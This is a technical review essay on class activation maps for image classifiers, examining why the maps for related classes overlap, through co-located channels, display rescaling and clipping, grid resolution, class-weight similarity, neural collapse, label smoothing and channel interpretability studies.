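*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) proposed a heatmap that shows the shared pattern by itself. The method arranges the activity of the last convolutional layer in a matrix with one row per grid cell and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each consisting of a pattern over the grid and a list of channel strengths. The heatmap shows the pattern of the largest component. If $G$ has rank one, that pattern is $v$.

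Eigen-CAM doesn't use class scores, class weights or gradients. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM can draw one map per class and Eigen-CAM can't, so the study could test how much maps change with the class only for Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect what a feature contributes to the prediction.

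Eigen-CAM is still good at finding objects. With VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation images, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report an error rate of 47.7 percent for boxes drawn from Eigen-CAM and 56.5 percent for boxes drawn from Grad-CAM. The comparison is unfair to Grad-CAM. Its figure matches the one that Selvaraju and colleagues published for the ImageNet challenge, which requires the right class as well as the right box, and the network misclassified 30.4 percent of the images. Eigen-CAM does not predict a class, so its score depends only on the box. Among the images that the network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's error is about 38 percent. On ResNet-101, the original class activation map had a lower error than Eigen-CAM even with the uneven scoring, at 48.3 percent against 55.3 percent.

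The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer Eigen-CAM, but it shows that a map computed without a class can locate the object in about half of the images. The largest component must therefore often lie on the object. When a class map covers the same object, much of its shape may come from this component and little from the class.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also altered two photographs with small perturbations, invisible to people, that made VGG-16 give a wrong label. The Eigen-CAM map stayed almost the same, while the Grad-CAM map changed along with the label. In these two images, the shared pattern survived the change of label, but the class maps contained more than that pattern. For photographs with several objects, they also drew the second component, which marked support for different categories than the first, as one would expect if such images have more than one strong pattern.

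### Measurements of co-located channels

*CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) gives the most direct evidence on whether channels are active in the same place. It studied three convolutional networks with unusually large filters. For a given class, it drew one map from the channels with positive weights, which support the class, and another from the channels with negative weights, which count against it. It then measured how often a box drawn around the bright region fitted the object, on ImageNet and on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the percentage of boxes that fitted.

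| Network | ImageNet, positive weights | ImageNet, negative weights | Birds, positive weights | Birds, negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| SLaK | 55.5 | 54.5 | 66.6 | 65.7 |
| RepLKNet | 60.1 | 7.4 | 79.0 | 30.9 |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the channels that count against a class locate the object as accurately as the channels that support it. Yasuki and Taki conclude that the two groups have closely aligned patterns of activity. If so, switching to another class, which reverses the sign of some channels' weights, would change the strength of the map's values more than their spatial pattern. However, two maps can score equally well because both give a good bounding box, yet be brightest on different parts of the object.

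RepLKNet behaves differently because few of its channels with negative weights are active on the object. An unrelated class may depend mainly on channels that are inactive in the image. Its raw map would then be weak and might not have the shared shape, although rescaling could still make it bright.

Yasuki and Taki also applied principal component analysis to the feature maps of 1,000 bird photographs. Eigen-CAM does nearly the same thing, but without first subtracting each channel's average. In ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, the first component accounted for more than half of the variation among the feature maps, with a clearly higher share in RepLKNet. They then used the first component alone to locate the birds. With RepLKNet, 93.6 percent of the boxes fitted, compared with 91.0 percent for the best class activation map, so knowing the species did not help to find the bird.

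The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method needs a rule to decide which side of the pattern is the bird. Yasuki and Taki assume that the outermost cells of the grid are background. This works when the object is centred, which is also when one pattern is likely to dominate. The results may not generalise to all networks. With SLaK, the first component tended to mark small areas or places unrelated to the bird, and only 30.5 percent of the boxes fitted.

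A share of one half is also well short of rank one. Suppose that half of each map's total squared value comes from a pattern shared by all classes, and that the remainders are orthogonal to each other. The cosine of two such maps is 0.5 if the shared pattern has the same sign in both, and −0.5 if it does not. That much co-location would make the maps of unrelated classes overlap considerably, but they would not look identical.

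Classes with high logits should overlap more than this. In the decomposition that Eigen-CAM uses, the largest pattern in a set of non-negative feature maps has no negative values, so all its cells add to the total. Every other pattern is orthogonal to it and must contain both positive and negative values, which partly cancel when the map is summed to give the logit. A class therefore reaches a high logit most easily through the largest pattern, which the classes share. This would help explain why Williamson and colleagues found so much overlap between the maps for a network's top two classes, and it would apply whether or not the two classes are related. A direct test would compute $G$ for each of their images and check whether the overlap rises with the largest pattern's share.

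### Rescaling

Rescaling removes the difference in total support between two classes, as in the earlier calculation for Blue Grosbeak and Grandala. Classes R and S likewise have identical displayed maps, although their logits are 8 and 4.

Rescaling preserves differences in pattern. The maps of P and Q both have a maximum of 4, and dividing by 4 gives the wing cell a value of 0.88 for P and 0.13 for Q. A reader can see this difference at the wing, though the brightest spot is on the body in both pictures.

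*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) examines the same loss across images. In one example, a network that tells cats from dogs with about 99 percent accuracy produces a stronger "dog" map for a photograph of a cat than for a photograph of a dog. Photographs that contain neither animal also get bright "dog" maps.

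To fix this, they put the maps for all images on a common scale. They fitted a smooth curve that sends the 10th and 90th percentiles of the map values over a whole dataset to 0.1 and 0.9, and they kept negative values. To test the result, they summed each map's values and correlated the total with the logit. For ordinary Grad-CAM maps, the correlation was 0.892 on ImageNet and 0.754 on a collection of cat and dog photographs. On the common scale, it rose to 0.999 and 0.995.

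The high figures are unsurprising where the network ends in pooling and a linear layer, since the raw map adds up to the logit by construction. The lower figures are more informative because they show how loosely the brightness of an ordinary displayed map follows the class score. The comparison both changes the scale and restores the negative values, so it can't show which change matters more. It is also made across different images, while overlap involves two classes on one image. Putting the two classes' maps on a common scale would still at least show which class has more support.

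### Clipping

Clipping a map sets its negative values to zero, which removes the evidence against the class. In the four-cell example, neither map has a negative cell, so clipping changes nothing. If class Q's weight for the wing mark were −1 instead, Q's raw map would be (2, 4, −1, 0) and its logit 5. With a weight of −2, the raw map would be (2, 4, −4, 0) and the logit 2. Clipping turns both maps into (2, 4, 0, 0). The raw maps have cosines of 0.63 and 0.18 with the map of P, but after clipping both have a cosine of 0.79, so clipping hides more of the difference between P and Q when the wing mark counts more strongly against Q.

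Selvaraju and colleagues justify clipping on the grounds that negative areas belong to other objects. This makes sense for a photograph of a cat next to a dog, but in a photograph of one bird, a negative cell may lie on the mark that rules out the wrong species. They found that clipping helps locate objects more accurately, but this does not show whether it helps tell classes apart.

Li and colleagues give an easily interpreted example of negative values. In their maps of handwritten digits for the class "7", areas to the left and lower left of the digit lower the score. A 7 should have no ink there, whereas several other digits do. An ordinary displayed map leaves these areas blank, so they seem irrelevant to the classification.

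Clipping and rescaling together can also turn a small positive value into a bright patch. For example, the raw map of "dog" on a photograph of a cat might be (−3, −5, −2, 0.1). Clipping sets the negative values to zero, and dividing by the maximum raises 0.1 to 1, as bright as a real dog's face would be. When Li and colleagues kept the negative values, the cat received lower values for "dog" than the background did, which is correct for a network that has to choose between the two animals.

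Leaving out the clipping step has its own drawback. *MinMaxCAM* (2021), for example, subtracts the unclipped map's minimum and divides by its range. If the map of a class is the shared pattern with its sign reversed, such as (−2, −4, −2, 0), the result is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). The background becomes the brightest area, although nothing there supports the class. A colour scale with a fixed zero and different colours for positive and negative values avoids this problem.

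Clipping doesn't always increase the overlap. If two maps are negative in the same cells, clipping removes some of their agreement. But clipped maps can't have a negative cosine, because they have no negative values. Two opposite maps have a cosine of −1 before clipping and 0 after it. Because clipping removes negative values, subtracting one displayed map from another does not recover the true difference, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with noisy pictures. When the wing cell of Q is −4, the true difference from P is 7.5, but the clipped maps differ there by only 3.5.

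### Grid size and receptive fields

The raw map has only one value per grid cell. ResNet-50, for example, turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square. A narrow bar on a bird's wing can be much smaller than that, so the cell that contains it will usually contain plain plumage too.

In the four-cell example, a coarser grid might combine the body and the wing into one cell. If that cell holds the sum of their values, the map of P becomes (2, 7.5, 0) and the map of Q becomes (2, 4.5, 0). The logits are still 9.5 and 6.5, but the cosine rises from 0.85 to 0.99. The maps still differ by 3, but now in the cell where both classes have their highest value, and they no longer show that the difference comes from the wing. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph can't restore this detail, because interpolation only fills in values between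 neighbouring cells.

A cell can also depend on much more of the image than the square it stands for, as *FAME* found. The area of the image that can affect a cell's value is called its *receptive field*. For the last layer of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, according to the software library that accompanies *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, and wide enough for each of the 49 cells to depend on every pixel.

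*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that, in practice, the influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Neighbouring cells still respond to overlapping parts of the image. A wing detector can therefore be active in a cell that the enlarged map places over the body, which makes it co-located with a body detector even if the two parts of the bird do not touch. Large receptive fields thus add to $G$ itself, and a better display can't remove their effect.

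Some evidence suggests that finer grids give better maps, though it comes from locating objects, not comparing classes. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, a widely used classifier, which changed its grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. With five guesses allowed, the error in locating objects fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent. They attribute the higher error to the coarser grid, but they also added a convolutional layer and retrained the network, so the grid was not the only change. Even a 14 × 14 grid can be too coarse for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this is why their maps failed to pick out bicycles in one photograph, and the markings that separate bird species are often even thinner relative to the image.

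Drawing the map from an earlier layer, where the feature maps are larger, gives a finer grid in any network. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from progressively earlier layers of a ResNet were worse at separating classes. Zhou and colleagues instead removed layers and retrained, which kept the map at the end of the network but raised GoogLeNet's classification error from 31.9 to 35.0 percent, counting only the top prediction.

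## Whether related classes have similar weights

Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-identical maps of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala to similar class weights. Measurements on dozens of networks mostly support the idea that lookalike classes have similar weights. How similar the weights are depends on how long the network trained, its training targets and the other classes it had to distinguish.

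### Sorted weight similarities

Zhang and colleagues measured weight similarity in the linear layers they trained on CLIP's unchanged image encoder. For each class, they computed the cosine between its weight vector and every other class's, then sorted the results from highest to lowest. They averaged these sorted lists over all classes to get one curve for each of three image collections. The first point of each curve is the average similarity between a class and the class with the most similar weights. They report that the average similarity over all pairs is low, but that each class has some others with highly similar weights. They don't give numerical values for the curves.

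The low average is not informative, because softmax training produces it almost automatically. Suppose that an image has pooled channel activity $h$, a list with one number per channel. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight vector of class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,(t_c - P_c)\,h$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and $P_c$ is the softmax probability. Both the $t_c$ and the $P_c$ add up to one, so the changes cancel when summed over all classes. Weight vectors that start near zero therefore keep a sum near zero. If $C$ vectors of equal length $r$ add up to zero, then

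$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c w_c\Big\|^2 = C r^2 + C(C-1)\, r^2\, \overline{\cos}$$

and the average cosine between two different classes is $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.002 for 525 bird species. The result is only approximate for Zhang and colleagues, whose optimiser rescales each step. But a network could give every pair of lookalikes nearly identical weights and still have an average close to zero.

The high similarity of nearest neighbours also needs a baseline, because the highest of several hundred cosines exceeds the average even for random vectors. With 512 entries per vector and 524 other classes, the highest cosine for random vectors would be about 0.13. The curves also omit the neighbours' names, so they show that classes have close neighbours but not whether those neighbours look alike. The classifier was highly accurate on Birds-525 but reached only 54 to 65 percent on the other four collections.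 At least two of the three curves therefore come from classifiers that often chose the wrong class, and some of the similar weights may belong to species that the classifier had not learned to tell apart.

The update rule explains why lookalikes could end up with similar weights. Each Blue Grosbeak photograph adds its channel activity to the Blue Grosbeak weight vector, and each Grandala photograph does the same for the Grandala vector. If both species activate a channel for blue plumage, both vectors grow in that channel. The rule also has an opposite effect, because each Blue Grosbeak photograph subtracts its activity from every wrong class's vector in proportion to that class's probability. It subtracts more from the Grandala vector than from most others because the Grandala is a likely mistake.

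### ImageNet classes and WordNet

In *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, Filus and Domańska (2025) compared class weights with a taxonomy for 24 convolutional networks and 18 vision transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a series of patches. All 42 networks were trained on ImageNet, which takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. Filus and Domańska measured the taxonomic similarity of two classes with a score that falls as the path between them in this tree gets longer. They computed the rank correlation between this score and the cosine similarity of the two classes' weights.

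The correlation was positive for every network, from 0.08 for MobileViT, a small transformer, to 0.375 for VGG19. The original ResNets and the DenseNets, which end in pooling and one linear layer, had correlations of about 0.26. VGG19's correlation doesn't apply to class activation maps, because its last layer takes its input from other fully connected layers instead of pooled feature maps.

These correlations are weak, but the measure is strict. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, most of them unrelated, such as shark and teapot. The ranking of unrelated pairs means little, yet they dominate the comparison. When Filus and Domańska arranged the cosines in a grid, with the classes in WordNet order, every network they pictured had blocks of high similarity along the diagonal, as a grid of WordNet similarities does. The nearest neighbours of individual classes show more clearly where the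 weights and the taxonomy agree.

| Class | Nearest in WordNet | Nearest by weights in ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
| Alp | volcano, promontory, cliff | valley, ski, mountain bike |
| Ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |
| Sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |

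For the tiger shark, the closest classes in WordNet and the classes with the most similar weights both include other sharks. For the ski, the two sets don't overlap. The closest classes in WordNet are other artefacts that look nothing like a ski, while the classes with the most similar weights are things that appear in the same snowy scenes. Filus and Domańska suggest that classes such as shark and scuba diver, or sleeping bag and tent, get similar weights because the two things often appear in the same photograph. The maps for "ski" and "alp" could then overlap on the snow, even though a ski does not look like a mountain.

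Some of the most similar pairs result from flaws in ImageNet's labels. In most of the networks, the closest pair is "missile" and "projectile", two classes that show the same kind of object and share some images. ImageNet also separates "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires, from "sunglasses", but the "sunglass" folder contains pictures of sunglasses. No network could learn properly distinct weights for such classes, and identical maps are correct for them.

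### Similar weights and confusions

If classes have similar weights because they share evidence, the network should also confuse them with each other. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) tested this in *Semantic Depth Matters* on five convolutional networks, two transformers and a hybrid. They trained all eight on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

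They first treated the weight cosines as links between classes and kept only the strongest links needed to connect all 100 classes without loops. For each remaining link, they found the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes and noted its depth in the WordNet hierarchy. The average depth was between 7.1 and 7.6, depending on the network, compared with about 8.5 for links chosen by WordNet similarity.

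Filus and colleagues regard a depth of 7 to 8 as specific. But on the path to "golden retriever", depth 7 is "animal", and "dog" only comes at depth 14. The average also combines close and distant links. Two dog breeds share a category at depth 14 or deeper, while a coral reef and a rock beauty (a reef fish) share only "object", at depth 3. The published comparison has no score for randomly linked classes, so it's hard to tell how far above chance the networks score.

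They then built a second set of links from each network's confusion matrix, which counts how often it mistakes one class for another. The more closely a network's weights followed WordNet, the more its links by weight overlapped with its links by confusion. This result is suggestive at best, since it appears only in plots of eight networks. The overlap matters for methods that compare a class with its closest rivals, because rivals chosen by confusion will not always be the classes with the most similar weights.

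Some other individual links also connect classes that are visually similar but taxonomically distant. EfficientNetV2 linked the coral reef to the rock beauty, a fish, and the training photographs that fitted this link worst showed a reef from a distance and a fish out of water. MaxViT linked "robin" to "stage". Filus and colleagues suspect this is because both have sky in the background and because musical equipment resembles the branches robins sit on.

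### Changes during training

In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) tracked the weight cosines of six networks over 400 epochs, or passes through the training images. For each class, they averaged the highest 5 percent of its cosines. This average rose quickly, peaked around epoch 15 in convolutional networks and around epoch 40 in transformers, and then fell before levelling off. The average over all pairs stayed close to zero. Agreement with WordNet rose for about 25 epochs and then fell slightly.

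The update rule explains this sequence. At the start, the network gives all classes similar probabilities, so training subtracts each image's features about equally from the weight vectors of all wrong classes, and the features that related classes share build up in both of their vectors. Once the network gives unrelated classes little probability, the remaining probability goes to the related classes, so the subtraction falls mainly on them and pushes their vectors apart.

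In these networks the second phase stopped early. In the two networks that Filus and Żarski picture, the cosine similarities between class weights still formed blocks at epoch 200, and these blocks matched groups such as animals and artefacts.

### Neural collapse

The differences between related and unrelated classes can shrink much further with longer training under suitable conditions. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks were classifying practically all training images correctly. They found that four things happen together, which they call *neural collapse*.

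1. The last-layer features of all training images in a class, which here are their pooled channel activities, converge on the average for that class.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and form equal angles with each other.
3. Each class weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class average.
4. The network picks the class whose average is closest to the image.

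Under neural collapse, the cosine between every pair of class weight vectors approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Ordinary training gives roughly this value on average. For three classes it is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, and for 1,000 classes it is −0.001, almost a right angle. Under neural collapse, the weights of the Blue Grosbeak would therefore be no closer to those of the Grandala than to those of a pelican, and similar weights could not explain why the maps of the two blue birds look alike.

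The experiments used conditions that favour this outcome. Every class had the same number of images, and the mathematical definition assumes at least as many channels as classes. Papyan and colleagues left out data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping and flipping images, which makes the training set harder to fit perfectly. On ImageNet, they used 600 images per class, about half of the full set, and trained for 300 epochs. Their ResNet152 classified 64.5 percent of test images correctly, compared with about 78 percent for the usual version, which is the kind of network people normally draw maps for.

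Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its characteristics appear before training error reaches zero and then develop gradually. In Papyan and colleagues' measurements, the spread of the cosines shrinks towards zero during training. Filus and Domańska found blocks in ordinary ImageNet networks, which shows that those networks had not reached equal angles. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers cannot collapse fully, because only their linear layer is trained and CLIP's encoder is fixed, so the class averages do not move.

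Even under complete collapse, the maps of related classes would be more alike than those of unrelated ones. Equal angles fix the product $w_c^\top w_d$, but the overlap of two maps also depends on the image, through $G$. For example, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If channel 1 is four times as strong as channel 2 and the two channels are active in different cells, the cosine of the two maps is $(16-1)/(16+1) = 0.88$, because both classes give the stronger channel the same weight.

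A collapsed network would be useful for comparing related and unrelated classes because, on a training image, all wrong classes would have the same logit, apart from any bias. If the related class's map still overlapped more with the correct class's map than an unrelated class's map did, its logit could not be the reason. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. It would have to use training images, since *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that ResNet18's features did not collapse for test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

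Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that features still carry some information about visual similarity even when collapse seems complete. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters as predicted, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. They separated these with a clustering method, trained a linear classifier on the result, and recovered the original ten classes with 93 percent accuracy on test images, almost as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

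The more different two merged classes looked, the more clearly they separated. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains formed clusters visibly separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. When they merged the same 100 classes at random, the classes within a group were much easier to separate.

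In an experiment closer to the question of related classes, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, which gave 20 labels in ten indistinguishable pairs. If the collapse were complete, the two halves of "cat" would be as far apart as a cat and a truck. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, although less so than earlier in training. So the network kept some of the similarity between classes even though the labels treated all 20 as equally distinct.

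This evidence concerns distances between features, so it applies to class weights only to the extent that the weights follow the class averages. It also may not hold for every network architecture, since Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters within merged classes in ResNet and DenseNet, but not in VGG.

### Label smoothing

The training targets can also push the weights towards equal angles. An ordinary classifier trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. *Label smoothing* takes a small share $\varepsilon$ from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes. The targets become $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/C$ for the correct class and $\varepsilon/C$ for each wrong one. The softmax meets them exactly when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

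$$\log \frac{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/C}{\varepsilon/C}$$

which is 9.1 for 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This gap is the same for every wrong class. On a Blue Grosbeak photograph, the network should give "Grandala" and "transverse flute" the same logit. Ordinary targets set no finite gap, so the Grandala can stay much closer to the correct class than the flute does.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) describes what this does to the geometry of the last layer. The paper treats each class weight vector as a template for its class. The squared distance between an image's features and a template is

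$$\|h - w_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\, h^\top w_c + \|w_c\|^2$$

so if all templates have the same length, equal logits mean equal distances. To see whether networks behave this way, the study picked three classes at a time and projected the features of their images onto the plane through the three templates. With label smoothing, the features formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. Without it, the clusters were broader and the triangle was less regular. Similar classes remained harder to separate than others in both cases, even on the training images.

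Later studies disagree on how much of the relation between classes label smoothing removes. *COLAM* (2020) found that smoothing generally increases the distances between templates. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports that when a network was trained with smoothing on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, its class centres ended up equally far apart, whereas ordinary training left some closer than others. The paper proposes a variant of smoothing that preserves these differences. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues instead that smoothing separates similar classes more clearly without damaging the relations between classes.

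The disagreement is partly about what counts as a relation. Smoothing removes much of the variation within a class, such as one dog looking more like a cat than another dog does. That doesn't settle whether dogs as a whole stay closer to cats than to trucks. The result on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, also may not hold for hundreds of bird species.

To test the explanation that Zhang and colleagues give, one could train the same network on the same birds with and without label smoothing, then compare the maps for related species on the same photographs. If similar weights cause the maps to overlap, smoothing should reduce the overlap. If the overlap persisted while the weights moved apart, the more likely cause would be channels that respond in the same places.

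### Training against different rivals

The update rule also makes a class's weights depend on the other classes in the label set. Each wrong class loses weight in the channels that an image activates, by an amount that depends on the other classes. With only two classes, every update to one weight vector is the opposite of the update to the other. If both vectors start at zero, then $w_2 = -w_1$, and the two raw maps are negatives of each other, with a cosine of −1. Blue Grosbeak and Grandala, whose maps look the same in a network with 525 classes, would have opposite maps in a network trained on only those two classes.

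In *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied how the map of a class changes with the class it is paired against. They trained a separate two-class network for every pair of classes in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes with hand-drawn object outlines. They then drew Grad-CAM maps, thresholded them at 0.15 and measured their intersection over union with the outlines.

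The score for a class varied widely with its rival. For bottles, it was 0.40 with "chair" as the rival and 0.19 with "horse". A single network with all 20 classes averaged 0.27 across the classes, while the combined maps from all 19 two-class networks scored 0.35. Using only the best three rivals for each class gave 0.40, but Meng and colleagues picked those rivals by their scores on the same outlines used for the evaluation, so that figure is too favourable.

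The full table of results suggests why the rival matters. For cats, the average score is 0.51 against the six household rivals (bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa and television) and 0.40 against the five animal rivals. Shared animal features could explain the lower score, since fur or legs do not help to separate a cat from a dog. But cows do not show the same pattern, averaging 0.36 against the household rivals and 0.38 against the animals.

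The setting may be the better explanation. Whatever two classes have in common, including the background, is of little use for separating them. Cats and sofas both appear indoors, so the network has to use the cat itself to tell them apart, while grass is enough to distinguish a cow from a sofa. The confusions in the 20-class network also fit this explanation. When Meng and colleagues grouped the classes by how much probability the network gave to each wrong answer, cats and dogs ended up with chairs, sofas and televisions, while cows and sheep joined birds and aeroplanes.

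The experiment doesn't isolate the class weights, because Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for each pair, which also changed the feature maps. Retraining only the last layer would be a cleaner test.

The benefit for locating objects is also doubtful. In the main evaluation on ResNet-152, maps from four chosen rivals scored 26.6 percent, slightly below the 27.2 percent of ordinary Grad-CAM. The score rose to 34.7 percent only when Meng and colleagues also combined maps from several layers. The 26.6 percent is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 for all 19 rivals. Using a different rival changes the map but does not reliably make it cover more of the object.

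Verenich, Velasquez and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Explainability of Image Classification in Scenarios with Class Overlap*, used two separate two-class networks to find what distinguishes COVID-19 from other pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one on COVID-19 against no COVID-19 and the other on pneumonia against no pneumonia, choosing not to train a network on one disease against the other. When both networks classified the same X-ray as positive, their maps overlapped heavily. Using two-class networks therefore doesn't prevent overlap when each disease has its own network and neither network is trained to tell the two diseases apart.

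To bring out the difference, Verenich and colleagues divided each map by its maximum, subtracted one from the other and applied an exponential:

$$K(M, M') = \exp\!\Big(\alpha \Big(\frac{M}{\max M} - \frac{M'}{\max M'}\Big)\Big)$$

A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the result on a smaller region. At $\alpha = 15$, a cell where the scaled maps differ by 0.5 gets a value of about 1,800, while a cell where they agree gets 1. The sharp focus of the pictures therefore comes partly from the formula. Because the two networks have different feature maps, the result also can't be read as a difference between two sets of weights on the same channels.

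The method picked out the wheels in photographs of cars after one network had learned "car wheel" and the other "car", although the wheel network had trained on only 13 images. On X-rays, the method highlighted smaller regions, but no radiologist had marked where the signs of COVID-19 were, so these regions could not be checked. The COVID-19 network had only 79 positive images for training and validation, compared with 2,563 for the pneumonia network. The positive images for the two diseases also came from different collections, so some of the highlighted regions may reflect how the X-rays were made.

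## What a shared channel represents

The weights for "ski" and "alp" are similar in ResNet-101, probably because both classes use channels that respond to snow. Similar weights alone don't show that the network has a concept common to both classes. A shared channel would also have to respond to one recognisable thing, and that thing would have to count as evidence for both classes for the same reason.

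- **A shared part.** The channel responds to something that both objects have, such as the fur of two dog breeds or the wheels of a car and a truck.
- **A shared setting.** The channel responds to surroundings in which both objects appear, such as snow or water.
- **Several patterns.** The channel responds to things that have nothing to do with each other, and each class may use a different one. Researchers call such a channel *polysemantic*.

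### The same place for different reasons

Suppose a photograph shows a pair of skis in front of a snowy slope. A snow channel has the value 5 in each slope cell and a weight of 1 for both "ski" and "alp", so it adds 5 to both maps in those cells. The snow is part of the mountain that "alp" refers to, but it is only the place where people tend to photograph skis.

Now suppose the channel also responds to white fur, so training has given it a weight of 1 for "polar bear". The "polar bear" map also has a value of 5 on the slope, although there is no fur in the picture. All three maps could look the same, and none would show why the slope contributes to the class score.

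The map also doesn't show which channels the support comes from, as in the earlier example of plumage and outline. Finding out what a channel responds to requires examining it across many images.

### Matching channels to concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared channels with 1,197 visual concepts that people had labelled in images, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions. They then computed the intersection over union between the areas above that threshold and the areas labelled with each concept, across the whole collection. They counted a channel as a detector for a concept if this score was above 0.04.

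That threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. A low threshold is partly unavoidable because the top 0.5 percent of a channel's activity can't cover a large object. To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed human raters the image patches that most activated each channel in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on scenes. People could interpret 194 of the 256 channels. For those, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. Just over half of all the channels therefore had an automatic label that people found accurate.

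Some channels responded to more than one kind of thing. In GoogLeNet, one was active on horses and dogs, and another on white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues describe both as generalisations of a concept. This is convincing for horses and dogs, which both have legs and fur. The other channel might respond to any smooth white shape or to two unrelated patterns, and a few example images aren't enough to tell which. Their method keeps only the best-matching concept for each channel, so its counts don't show how many channels respond to a second one.

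In another experiment, researchers applied a random rotation to AlexNet's 256 channels, making each channel a blend of all the original ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network classifies exactly as before.

In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the class activation maps don't change either. If $f$ is the list of channel values in one cell and $Q$ is the rotation, rotating the class weights in the same way gives

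$$(Q w_c)^\top (Q f) = w_c^\top Q^\top Q f = w_c^\top f$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. The result is the original value of the map. A network whose channels match concepts and one whose channels match hardly any can therefore produce identical maps for every class on every image, so the overlap between maps can't show whether the channels represent concepts.

The rotation also changes how many channels two classes share. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) share no channels. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both classes now use both channels, although the cosine between the vectors is still 0. Counting shared channels is informative only if the network's own channels are more meaningful than arbitrary blends of them. The 80 percent drop is evidence that they are, at least in AlexNet.

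### Switching channels off

A channel can match a concept without having much effect on the classification. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested this by setting one channel's weights and bias to zero and measuring how the accuracy changed for each class. It used AlexNet networks trained on 365 kinds of scene or on ImageNet.

| What the channel responds to | Classes that suffered most |
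|---|---|
| Beds | youth hostel (down 23 percentage points), bedroom (down 15) |
| Waterfalls | waterfall (down 50), fountain, hot spring |
| Signs on a white background | ambulance, tow truck, pop bottle |

Removing the bed channel reduced accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent. The loss was concentrated in a few classes, and the ones named in the table are all scenes with beds.

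The sign channel could make maps overlap even for unrelated classes. An ambulance and a tow truck are both vehicles, but a pop bottle has little in common with them except printed lettering. If the channel has positive weights for all three classes, the lettering on an ambulance will also add to the map for "pop bottle".

For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, removing the channel lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some large drops are likely by chance when looking at the worst of 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random blends of channels. Removing these blends hurt the worst-affected class less than removing real channels did, which agrees with the rotation experiment.

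They also used each channel's scores on all the labelled concepts to predict which class depended most on that channel. The prediction was right for 39 percent of channels, far better than chance with 365 classes. For most channels, though, knowing what the channel matched was not enough to identify that class.

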